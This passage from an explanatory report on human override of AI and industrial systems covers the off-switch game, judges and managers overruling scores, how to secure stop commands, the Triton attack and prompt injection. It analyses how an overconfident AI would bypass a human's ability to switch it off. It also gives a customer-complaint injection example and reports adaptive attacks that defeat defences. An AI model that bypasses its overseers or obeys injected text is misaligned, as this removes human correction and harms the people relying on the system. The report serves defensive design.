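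The result changes if the system's own estimates are wrong. Suppose it puts the chance of a good outcome at 0.99 when the true figure is still 0.8. It would then calculate that it should bypass anyone who errs more than about 2% of the time. With a human who errs 10% of the time, it would act and earn 4 on average, instead of the 6.8 it would have earned by asking her. If it instead put the chance at 0.5 and the human erred 40% of the time, it would switch itself off and give up the average of 4 it could have earned by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

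*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, with an imperfectly rational human, a system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences. Uncertainty isn't sufficient, though. In the example, a system with perfectly accurate probabilities would still bypass a human who errs 40% of the time. Designers should therefore not let the system decide whether a person can intervene. A gate outside the model works however confident the model is, and the designer can use the calculation to decide whether the gate's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

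### Managers and judges who overrule a score

The error rate is an empirical matter, and some of the best evidence comes from workplaces where people may overrule a statistical score.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone they liked. Turnover was the firms' main problem, since the median worker left after 99 days. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer.

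In this study, a manager makes an exception by hiring an applicant with a lower test score while one with a higher score goes unhired. The 445 managers made, on average, about 22% of the exceptions open to them. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for 6 to 7% less time. If managers had made exceptions because they had useful information that the test missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better people.

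The firms did not assign exception rates at random. The data also don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a red applicant after every green one had declined would seem to have overruled the test. But the pattern remained in groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this should happen less often. The managers also don't seem to have accepted less loyal workers in return for higher productivity, because in the firms that recorded output per hour, exceptions did not clearly raise it.

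Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm recommended whether to release or detain each defendant before trial, and the judges overrode it in 18% of cases. Judges release defendants at different rates, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, but the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the more lenient judges' results.

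Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their discretion raised the share of released defendants who missed a court date or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges would have done better by releasing the same share of defendants at random, though the margin of error is wide.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for apparently similar defendants, so the difference seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious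 violent crime while on release.

Both studies concern people who replace one decision with another many times a week. The waterworks operator, by contrast, has to recognise that something is badly wrong and stop it, but she doesn't need to know the right dose.

### When people and AI systems do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

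The average combines gains and losses. When people were better alone, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI system was better alone, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In one set of experiments, the same AI system design reached 73% accuracy on two tasks. People identified 81% of birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI system. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI system, which was still below the system's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement.

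People made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. Showing them an explanation or the system's confidence made no significant difference, which suggests that a better screen may not fix poor overrides. Hardly any of the experiments split the task in advance so that the person and the system each did the part they were better at.

These experiments predate the current models. If AI systems have since overtaken people at more tasks, giving humans the final decision probably lowers accuracy on more tasks now than it did in 2023. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the meta-analysis, argues that researchers have neglected how people learn to work with an AI system. The objection is fair, because people can't learn when to overrule a system without finding out how the decisions turned out.

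A common compromise is to send a person only the cases where the system has low confidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 such items. They rejected 23% of the AI's right suggestions and 39% of its wrong ones. With the payoffs of the constructed case, overrides improve the result only if the rejection rate for wrong suggestions is more than twice the rate for right ones, so these results fall just short of break-even. When people rejected a wrong suggestion, they found the right answer only 28.9% of the time. That low rate matters a great deal for an override that replaces the output, though not for one that only stops the system.

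### Overrides and discrimination

People are supposed to correct an AI's discrimination as well as its inaccuracy. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of real applicants for a small loan or job, chose one applicant from each pair, and earned more if that applicant repaid more or worked better. Some participants had no AI support, some had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and some had a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which kind they had.

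Participants followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one. When the AI graded one applicant two steps higher than another, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

Without AI, participants favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. With the generic AI, which favoured men and Germans, participants discriminated against women instead. They overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences, which weakened the effect of the fair AI and did not cancel out the generic AI's bias.

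In another hiring experiment, at the University of Washington, people's choices mirrored the bias of a simulated AI, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Neither experiment is evidence that having a person in charge is enough to make decisions fair.

### The costs of asking and stopping

Even a correct override takes time. At full speed, the refund agent pays 7,200 refunds an hour. If a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, the shop would need 60 people to keep up. At a wage of 24 euros an hour, each check costs 20 cents. A 5-euro refund with a 1% chance of being invalid has an expected loss of 5 cents, so checking it would lose the shop money even if the reviewer made no mistakes. A 50-euro refund with a 5% chance of being invalid has an expected loss of 2.50 euros, so it is worth checking.

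Unnecessary stops can easily outnumber necessary ones when faults are rare. Suppose the waterworks takes a sample every two hours, or 4,380 a year, one in 1,000 samples wrongly shows too much chlorine, and a real fault occurs once every two years. The operator would then see about four false alarms a year, and about nine in ten high readings would be false.

Closing the outlet is also dangerous, because when pressure in the pipes drops, dirty groundwater can enter through cracks and fire hydrants may run dry. With these figures, closing the outlet after a single high reading makes sense only if an overdose would be at least nine times as harmful as a needless closure.

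A second sample would help a lot. If errors in the two samples are independent, two false readings in a row would occur about once in 230 years. A spoiled batch of chemicals could affect both tests and break that independence, so the operator should use a different test kit for the second. The second test takes 15 minutes, which reduces the plant's safety margin from 70 minutes to 55. She can also stop the dosing pump after the first reading, because 15 minutes without chlorine does little harm while the tank is full. She can then wait for the second reading before closing the outlet.

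This works because the plant has about an hour to spare. Uber also tried to avoid unnecessary stops when it suppressed braking for one second in its test cars, but in the Tempe crash that second was most of the time left before impact.

### What average accuracy leaves out

Defenders of human discretion can object that these studies measure the wrong thing. *Better together*, a legal analysis, points out that the main purpose of overseers under Article 14 of the AI Act is to reduce risks. The article does not ask them to raise average accuracy. An overseer could make slightly worse decisions on most days and still be worth employing because she stopped one disaster.

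Suppose a bank's reviewers cost it 100,000 euros a year in mistaken overrides. Once every 20 years on average, the scoring system fails in a way that costs 5 million euros, and the reviewers have an even chance of stopping it. They therefore prevent an average of 125,000 euros in losses a year, which is more than their mistakes cost, so the bank should keep them. But there is an 84% chance that no such failure would occur during a study of three and a half years, about as long as the one on bail, and the reviewers would then appear only to do harm.

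The objection is sound, but it assumes that reviewers have an even chance of catching a serious fault. People who rarely see a serious fault are bad at spotting one, so the bank would need evidence that its reviewers would catch it. The objection also supports a narrower power than judges and hiring managers have. To prevent a disaster, somebody must be able to stop the system when its behaviour is plainly abnormal, but they don't need to be able to replace individual scores they disagree with.

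Accuracy can also be measured only against an agreed goal. Angelova and colleagues chose to study bail decisions partly because the law gives bail judges a single measurable aim. At sentencing, judges may pursue several aims, and an override that looks like a mistake by one measure may serve another aim. If the system serves only some of those aims, somebody has to weigh the rest and answer for the result.

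The right to contest a decision is a stronger reason to keep human overrides. An applicant who challenges a refused loan may bring a payslip that the scoring system didn't have, and somebody must have the power to act on it. This resembles the cases in which the best judges did well, because the reviewer has relevant information that the system lacked. Appeals are biased towards wrongful refusals, since people whom the bank wrongly approved rarely complain.

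### Deciding who may override, and when

The calculation from the off-switch game gives a general test for sending a case to a person. If the system would otherwise act, referral pays when

$$(1-p)\,L\,c \;>\; p\,G\,b + d$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the action is good, $G$ the gain if it is and $L$ the loss if it isn't. As before, $c$ is the share of bad actions that the person stops and $b$ the share of good ones she blocks, while $d$ is the loss from asking her, including delay. Referral is favoured by large and irreversible losses, and by information that only the person has, which raises $c$ without raising $b$. The probabilities should come from past results, not from the system's confidence. In a policy brief on the AI Act, Walter (2023) recommends using human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. That standard is too strict for an emergency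 stop, because real emergencies may be too rare to provide the proof.

When a case fails the test, people can still supervise less directly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a human "over the loop", who sets the objectives and reviews overall performance but not each decision. The table shows how the test applies to the kinds of cases discussed here.

| Case | Who decides | Stated reason |
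|---|---|---|
| Sign of immediate danger | Anyone on shift may stop the system | Afterwards, in a sentence |
| Restart after a stop, or lifting a safety limit | A second authorised person | Beforehand |
| Large or irreversible action | A named approver with time to check | For approval as well as refusal |
| Decision that the affected person contests | A reviewer with power to reverse it | Yes, and the person receives it |
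| Routine decision where the system has the better record | The system, while a person reviews totals and samples | For every exception |

An emergency stop needs the fewest conditions, because writing a justification takes time and a mistaken stop is usually recoverable. This reasoning doesn't apply to decisions about people. In the bail study, pretrial officers could recommend an override only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval, and nearly all their overrides were towards detention. Detention harms the defendant, even though it may look like the cautious choice, so overrides towards either detention or release need a reason.

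Letting only the best decision-makers override is difficult because it is hard to tell who they are. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases per judge, and their estimates for individuals were still too imprecise to show reliably who was good. Most employers will have less data. Hoffman and colleagues suggest limiting the discretion of managers who make many exceptions, or giving managers more feedback on how their hires turn out. They warn that limits could demoralise managers and would hurt those who do know better.

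For a high-risk system in the EU, a fixed quota of overrides would probably also conflict with Article 14, which requires that the overseer be able to override an output in any particular situation. A threshold that triggers a review of somebody's past overrides is safer. Emergency stops should be exempt from both, because an operator who had already stopped the pump three times that month might hesitate to stop it a fourth time.

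Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for better guidance on when to override. A useful rule is that the reason given for an override must name a fact the system didn't have or got wrong, such as the payslip or the second water sample, so "professional judgement" wouldn't count. Stated reasons are still weak evidence of what drove a decision. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found that judges in pretrial hearings invoked risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. An employer should therefore also check how the overridden cases turned out.

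Asking people for reasons only when they disagree with the system adds paperwork to overriding, which gives them another incentive to agree besides avoiding blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases, apparently because judges get less of the blame for a bad outcome if they followed a recommendation. The employer can reduce the added incentive by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where people accept the system's output.

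## Protecting the override from misuse without blocking it

A rule about who may override an AI system works only if the system can identify who is giving the command. At the waterworks, the button that closes the tank outlet protects the town from an overdose. An outsider who can send the same command can cut off the town's water, and one who can change the chlorine target can poison the supply. The company therefore has to treat the override as a privileged command and keep outsiders from using it.

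A login is the obvious protection, but it also delays the rightful operator. A robot that can strike somebody in 2.5 seconds leaves no time to type a password. The waterworks has a margin of 70 minutes, so a 20-second login hardly matters. The greater danger there is that the login fails altogether, perhaps because the operator has forgotten a new password or the phone that receives her confirmation code is dead. If this happens one time in 50, login failures alone would account for a fifth of the failures that the waterworks requirement allows. If the requirement allowed the override to fail only once in 100 faults, the plant could not meet it with this login.

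ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2025), the draft second edition of ISO/IEC 25059, lists intervenability as a security sub-characteristic alongside authenticity, accountability and non-repudiation. Authenticity means that people can verify who sent a command, and non-repudiation means that the sender can't later deny sending it. These checks take time and can fail, but intervenability requires the command to arrive before the harm occurs. The designer therefore has to decide how much checking fits into the time available. Testers should include the login in the engagement time and count a failed login as a failed override.

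### Separate rights to stop, steer and restart

How strictly to guard a command depends on how much harm misuse would cause and how much delay would cause. These harms differ so much between commands that one login for all of them would be too strict for some and too lax for others.

| Command at the waterworks | Cost of misuse | Cost of delay | Suitable access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the dosing pump | Small while the tank is full | A larger overdose | Button open to anyone in the building |
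| Close the tank outlet on site | The town loses its water | Overdosed water reaches the town | Button in the locked control room, no login |
| Send either command from outside | The same, but from anywhere in the world | Small if staff are on site | Personal login with two kinds of proof |
| Change the chlorine target | Poisoning that may go unnoticed | Usually small | Personal login, within fixed limits |
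| Restart after a stop | The hazard returns | A longer interruption | Two people, each with a personal login |
| Reprogram the override itself | The override may fail without warning | Almost none | Key switch on site |

A locked control-room door can replace a login, and because the operator passes through it at the start of her shift, it doesn't delay her in an emergency. This works only for people on site. If a stop command works over the internet, anyone who can steal a password could send it. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) describes requiring more than one kind of proof for remote access, such as a password and a card, as accepted best practice, but notes that a password may be enough in a room already protected by a locked door.

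Stopping in the wrong place can be dangerous, which is a reason to let anyone request a stop but have a trained person decide where it happens. Passengers can pull an emergency brake on many trains, but on some lines the driver can delay the braking until the train has left a tunnel, where a fire would be much harder to escape.

Steering needs tighter control than stopping because people may not notice when it is misused. Staff at a plant soon notice a stopped pump, but a slightly higher chlorine target looks like normal operation. In February 2021, officials in Oldsmar, Florida, announced that an intruder had used remote access to raise the lye setting at the city's water plant from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator saw the change and reversed it. A former city manager later said that an employee had probably caused the change by mistake. The plant would have been safer if its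 software had rejected any setting outside a fixed range, because such a limit protects against both stolen passwords and mistakes.

Two-person approval suits restarts because a mistaken restart brings the hazard back, while waiting for a colleague usually means only lost production. Requiring it for stops would leave an operator working alone at night unable to stop the system. IEC 62443-3-3, an international standard for securing industrial control systems, therefore advises against dual approval where someone has to respond immediately, as in an emergency shutdown.

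Even if restarting the plant requires two people, an attacker who has stolen access to the stop command can keep the plant shut down by repeating it. The operator should therefore be able to switch off remote stopping while the stop buttons in the building keep working. Limiting the number of stops would be a bad solution because it could block a stop that is really needed.

### How industrial standards keep essential functions available

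Security staff who come from office computing may install protections that are dangerous in a plant. The introduction to IEC 62443-3-3, reproduced by the Indian standards body in BIS's *Industrial Communication Networks* (2013), warns that office security measures, as often deployed, can cause the loss of essential functions, including emergency procedures. Measures for industrial systems should not be able to cause such losses. The standard treats identifying the truly essential functions as a key step, since a security measure may sometimes interrupt the others temporarily. At the waterworks, a security measure could delay the weekly reports by a day, but it should not disable the pump switch.

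IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), the full standard, sets out support for essential functions as a common constraint before its requirements on logins, passwords and logs, so this constraint limits all of them. The system must not lock accounts that people use for essential functions, even temporarily. Recording an operator's actions must not noticeably slow the system's response. In a plant that has to run continuously, a failure of the service that issues digital certificates must not interrupt essential functions.

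The rule on locked accounts prevents an attack as well as an accident. Office systems commonly lock an account after several wrong passwords. If the waterworks did this, an attacker could lock the operator out of her override by entering a few wrong passwords.

Stouffer and colleagues reach similar conclusions. For industrial plants, they put safety first, followed by availability, integrity and confidentiality, whereas office security usually starts with confidentiality. They note that passwords on the consoles of critical processes could lock operators out or delay them, and suggest physical or network isolation where a password isn't advisable. If staff share passwords, the company should keep a copy somewhere secure that they can reach in an emergency. Fingerprint readers can also reject legitimate users, such as those who must wear gloves for their job.

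They also write that any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every login, since every login occasionally fails. But an unprotected control also impairs safety, so in practice the company has to compare the two risks. A locked door doesn't protect an open console from insiders or from attackers who can reach it through a network. Manual valves and pressure relief valves avoid part of this dilemma, because nobody can operate them over a network.

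These requirements may soon carry more legal weight in Europe. A draft amendment to the part of IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* that covers components maps that part's requirements to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027.

### The 2017 Triton attack

In August 2017, attackers tried to reprogram a petrochemical plant's emergency shutdown system. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) places the plant in Saudi Arabia. *Triton (2017)*, from the NATO-accredited cyber-defence centre CCDCOE, says only that it was probably in the Middle East, and links the attack to a research institute owned by the Russian government.

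According to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, Triton was the first malware aimed directly at a safety instrumented system, a set of controllers that bring a process to a safe state when it becomes dangerous. The attackers gained remote access to the workstation engineers used to program the controllers and used it to load their own code. When a check of the code failed, some controllers went into a safe state and shut the plant down. The investigation that followed uncovered the malware.

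Miller, Brubaker and colleagues (2019) concluded in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* that the attackers had apparently caused the shutdown by accident. In Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?*, the security specialist Mike Assante says there are only two reasons to attack a safety system: to trigger a shutdown or to prevent one when the plant needs it. The article adds that attackers can cause a shutdown fairly easily by other means, which makes prevention the more plausible aim. If the code had passed the check, the plant might have kept running with an emergency shutdown that no longer worked, and the operators might not have known until they needed it.

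In the end, the plant's controllers protected it by triggering a shutdown when they could not verify their own code. This is a good default where a shutdown is safe, though it also gives anyone who can corrupt the code a way to halt production. Stouffer and colleagues recommend precautions that act earlier, such as keeping the key switch on a safety controller in the "Run" position except during programming, and putting safety systems on physically separate network switches. Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, said that the keys at this plant were in the programming position. Leaving them there saves engineers a walk to the cabinet for each change, but it also lets someone make changes remotely.

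The case is not unique. By April 2019, Miller and colleagues were responding to an intrusion by the same attackers at another critical facility.

### Signatures, logs and a separate path

A remote stop command needs proof of its origin. The operator's device can add a digital signature, which it computes from the command and a secret key. The receiver can use the signature to verify that the command came from that device and that nobody changed it on the way. If each command also includes a number that increases every time, the receiver can reject a genuine "restart" that an attacker recorded and sent again later.

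A check like this can also reject a genuine command, for example because a certificate has expired or two devices' clocks don't match. It makes sense to check stop commands less strictly than restarts. If the waterworks receives a correctly signed stop command whose time stamp is an hour old, it should stop the pump and raise an alarm, but it should reject a restart command with the same defect.

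A stop command doesn't have to be secret, so encrypting it matters much less than encrypting customer data. Stouffer and colleagues point out that encrypting and authenticating each message takes time, and that tools which look for suspicious traffic may be unable to read encrypted messages. They advise companies to be clear about what a security measure should achieve, and to test whether the added delay is acceptable, before installing it.

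Logs should record who sent each command, when, and what the system did. For a stop command, the system should stop first and write the record afterwards, so that a full disk can't block the stop. Shared accounts make the record much less useful because they don't show which person acted. A control room without a login has the same problem, but the company can partly make up for it by using door card records and the shift roster.

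A separate network path keeps the stop available when an attacker or an ordinary fault overloads the main network. At the waterworks, this could be a cable from the control room straight to the pump's power switch. A second path over a public network, such as a mobile connection, also gives attackers another way in. It needs the same protection as the main path, and staff have to remember that it exists.

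### When the link to the operator fails

A system that loses contact with its operator can halt, continue or fall back to a reduced mode, and the choice determines what an attacker gains by cutting the link. Anyone who can jam the radio signal can stop a system that halts, or disable the override on one that continues.

Halting suits machines that are safe when stationary, but not an aircraft in flight or a waterworks that a town depends on. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires halting for autonomous mobile machines.

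Continuing unchanged is acceptable only if the system cannot do serious harm before somebody restores contact or reaches it in person. For most other systems, a reduced mode is the best choice. The waterworks could switch the pump from the AI system to a fixed dose matched to the flow of water, while the buttons on site keep working and an engineer drives over. The refund agent could keep assessing claims but hold every payment. The reduced mode must be safe and must not depend on the component that failed, so designers shouldn't base the fixed dose on the sensor covered in slime.

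The system also needs a rule for when to treat the link as lost. Often the operator's side sends a short signal, known as a heartbeat, at regular intervals, and the system reacts after a certain number fail to arrive. Suppose the operator's side sends one heartbeat a second and the network loses 1% of them at random. A system that halts after three missed heartbeats in a row will halt needlessly about every 12 days. With five, this would happen about once in 320 years, but the system would take two seconds longer to react to a real failure. Real networks tend to lose signals in bursts, so needless halts will be more common than in this example.

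A five-second delay is too long for the robot that can reach somebody in 2.5 seconds. Sending ten heartbeats a second would cut the delay to half a second, and on the same assumption, needless halts would still occur only about once in 32 years.

### Keeping commands apart from untrusted text

Unlike the pump switch, a language-model agent can treat a customer's letter as an operator's command, because it receives both as text. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material that the agent is only supposed to process. For example, a customer of the refund shop might claim in a complaint that the operator has lifted the 50-euro limit. *IH-Benchmark* showed that models don't reliably rank such text below their instructions.

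The operator's commands should therefore travel through a channel that customers cannot write to. When she presses "hold all refunds", the payment service should apply the hold without consulting the model, so a customer cannot block it by persuading the model to ignore it. The separate channel also protects against false stops, because a customer who writes "the operator has halted all refunds" in a complaint cannot make the payment service stop them.

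This is harder for steering, because a correction such as "check that the photographs show the right product" has to pass through the model, which is the only component that can apply it. The harness can verify that the correction came from the operator, label it as the operator's, and remove any imitation of that label from a complaint. But the model still has to treat labelled and unlabelled text differently. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data within a prompt, and that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection.

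The most convincing defences don't rely on the model to recognise an attack. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes a system called CaMeL, which uses two models. One sees only the trusted request and writes a small program to carry it out. The other reads the untrusted text and extracts the details the program needs, but it can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that break rules set in advance, such as sending a payment to an account number found in an email.

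On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, against 84% for a system without the defence. That is a small loss for an agent that handles money. However, the guarantees depend on rules that somebody has to write, and they don't stop a false statement in a complaint from misleading the model that reads it, so the agent may refund a kettle that was never broken. CaMeL also bases its plan on the original request, so it is less suited to work in which the next step depends on what the agent reads.

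Defences that train a model to resist injections, or filter suspicious text, have a weaker record. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere reported that attacks adapted to each defence could defeat 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original tests had mostly found attack success rates near zero. A supplier's claim that its agent blocks nearly all injections therefore means little unless the testers were free to adapt their attacks.

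### Remote disabling by third parties

So far the aim has been to keep outsiders away from the override, but some proposals would give a government or a manufacturer some control over other people's AI systems through the chips that run them. Their main purpose is to enforce American export controls, since smugglers have brought restricted chips into China.

The mildest version only verifies where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a question and times the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. In a stricter version, the chip runs at full speed only while it holds a valid licence. The licence expires, and the issuer can decline to renew it. This works like the lease that stops an agent's scattered jobs, except that someone other than the operator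 controls the renewal.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, rejected such controls in August 2025 in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch is a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. He compared it with the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device that gave the government a way to read private messages. Researchers soon found flaws in that chip. Reber wrote that remotely locking a stolen phone is different because the owner controls the feature. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object. A few days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, and customers may avoid a chip that a foreign government could switch off.

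Supporters of chip controls reply that Nvidia treats different mechanisms as if they were the same. A location check can't switch anything off. An expiring licence needs no backdoor, because the owner can know exactly how it works and install each renewal offline. Nvidia's chips already accept only firmware that the company has signed, so a thief who stole its signing keys could do great damage today.

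The reply is convincing for location checks, but less so for licences. If the issuer's renewal service failed, or a government used renewals as leverage, many data centres could lose computing power at about the same time, including some that hospitals rely on. The issuer could reduce this danger with long licences, a warning period and a rule that several independent parties must agree before it refuses a renewal. Long licences would also make the control much slower. A three-month licence might discourage smuggling, but it couldn't quickly stop an AI system that was already doing harm.

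American lawmakers have concentrated on verifying where chips are. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 and members of both parties introduced in the House, would require export-controlled chips to have a way to verify their location. As introduced, it does not require a remote shutdown, although Representative Bill Foster, a supporter, had also called for chips that won't start without a proper licence. Congress did not pass the bill that year. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional monitoring software that can report where customers' chips are, which is consistent with its view that the owner should be in control.

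### Open weights can't be recalled

Chip controls attract interest partly because developers can't shut down a model everywhere once others have copied its weights. In early 2023, Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the ones people had already downloaded still work. A developer that publishes weights deliberately is in the same position. It can take down the download page, change the licence for later versions and ask hosting companies to stop offering the model, but it can't stop a copy on a computer it doesn't control.

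Corrections have the same limit, because a developer that discovers a dangerous fault can publish a new version, but each user has to install it. Users can also retrain the model to remove a safeguard, including its training to accept correction. The developer therefore has to make its safety decisions before release, and afterwards any override depends on the people who run the copies or rent out the computers.

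If the waterworks' dosing software runs an open model on the company's own machines, no supplier or foreign government can withdraw the model overnight. A supplier that hosts the model can remove a faulty version from every customer within hours, but it can also cut off a version that works well. A company using a hosted model should therefore treat a withdrawal like a lost link and have the fixed dose ready. With an open model, the company has to follow the developer's warnings and install the corrections itself.

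## Testing the override before release

At the waterworks, an expired certificate or a new firewall rule could block the operator's stop command, and nobody would notice until the next overdose. The company therefore has to test the override in the configuration it will use in operation, with logins, signatures and firewalls switched on.

### What to measure

*Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (ISO/IEC TS 25058, 2024) lists what to measure. It sets no thresholds because they depend on the nature of each system, so the tester takes them from the requirement. ISO has marked the document for revision.

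Before testing, the company needs a running system with its controls built in, test cases written for those controls, and tools to send commands and record the system's responses. The tests should cover each control function, useful combinations of them, and the steps by which a controller takes and releases control. At the waterworks, one such combination is switching to manual, stopping the pump and closing the outlet.

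ISO/IEC names four things to check: correctness, duration, reliability and the number of operations. A control function is correct if the right command has its intended effect and a wrong command leaves the system in its current state. Testers can easily forget to test wrong commands. At the waterworks, they could enter a chlorine target outside the permitted range, order a restart with only one person's approval, and send a stop command with a forged signature, none of which should change the system's state.

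The test plan has to define what counts as a wrong command. Otherwise a tester might report a fault when the pump correctly obeys a stop command that has a valid signature but an old time stamp.

Testers measure the duration of the whole intervention and of its parts. For systems in risky environments, ISO/IEC recommends timing important steps, such as the transfer of control, separately. The designer can then see where to save time. For example, if a stop takes 40 seconds and the login takes 30 of them, a faster valve can save at most 10 seconds.

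Reliability is how consistently the control behaves, especially when something else goes wrong. ISO/IEC suggests fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose. Testers could freeze the dosing software, unplug the network cable, fill the log disk, install an expired certificate and cut the main power, trying the stop after each fault. Of the ten possible pairs of these faults, the most worth testing are those with a common cause, such as a flood that cuts both the power and the network.

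Testers inject only the faults they think of, and they might not think of slime on a sensor. They can partly solve this problem by injecting effects instead of causes. An injected sensor reading that is too high, too low or stuck at one value covers slime, a loose wire and many causes that nobody has imagined.

The number of operations includes every step the controller has to take, such as logging in, finding the right screen and confirming. A low number is good for a stop. For a restart, the designer deliberately added the second person's approval as an extra operation, so testers shouldn't recommend removing it to improve the score.

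ISO/IEC TS 8200 distinguishes verification from validation and recommends both for the transitions to each target state. In general engineering use, verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the need it was built for. For the waterworks override, verification would show that the pump stops and the valve closes within five minutes of the command, and validation would show that overdosed water stays in the tank.

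A tester can draw further test cases from the concepts in TS 8200. She can check that the display shows the correct state after the stop and that the system stays in the safe state for the required time. She should also make a transition fail halfway, for example by jamming the valve half closed, and see whether the operator finds out.

### The mechanism, the operator and the whole arrangement

It is better for the waterworks to test the valve mechanism alone before running a full exercise. A program can close and reopen the valve hundreds of times with no operator present, ideally before the plant goes into service. If the waterworks starts with a full exercise and the water gets out, it may be hard to tell whether the valve, the screen or the operator was at fault.

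The next test adds the operator, perhaps in a copy of the control room with simulated water. It shows whether she notices the fault, chooses the right control and uses it correctly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding ways oversight can reduce harm, and each needs a different test.

In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, so the tester can trigger an alarm and time the response. In error detection, the person has to find the fault, so the tester must not signal it. Synergy means that the person and the system do better together than either would alone, so the tester has to measure them both together and separately. An emergency stop needs only handover and error detection. Synergy matters when people replace individual decisions, such as loan refusals.

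A test of the whole arrangement uses the real plant, with the minimum night crew, the usual interruptions and the real telephone numbers. Only this test is likely to reveal problems such as the day manager having the key to the control room. The waterworks can run it with clean water and a falsified water test result, while a second tank can supply the town.

Some situations, such as a burst main or a citywide power cut, are too dangerous to stage, but a simulation can repeat them a thousand times. BSI describes a planned standard on verification and validation that includes simulating an AI system's setting, with the people and other systems around it. But simulated operators do what the programmer expects of them, so a simulation can't replace the exercise with the night crew.

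All this testing costs money, so the company has to set priorities. ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), a final draft, bases the choice of tests on risk. By that principle, the company should run many more trials on the chlorine outlet than on the button that stops the weekly report.

### How many trials must succeed

Suppose the company wants to claim that the stop mechanism fails in fewer than 1% of attempts. A mechanism that fails in exactly 1% would still succeed $n$ times in a row with probability $0.99^n$. For the claim to hold with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%:

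$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{so } n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

The company therefore needs 299 independent trials, all successful. At ten minutes to close and reopen the valve each time, the trials take about 50 hours. Ten successful trials would be too few, because a mechanism that fails one time in ten has a 35% chance of passing all ten.

The full waterworks requirement, which includes the operator, is success in nine of ten cases. *Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing* (2023) calculates that demonstrating the same target takes 29 trials with no failures, 46 with at most one, or 61 with at most two. The table also gives the numbers of trials for a 99% target, and the chance that a good mechanism that fails only once in 1,000 attempts would pass the 99% test.

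| Failures allowed | Trials to show 90% success | Trials to show 99% success | Chance that the good mechanism passes the 99% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 46 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 61 | 628 | 97% |

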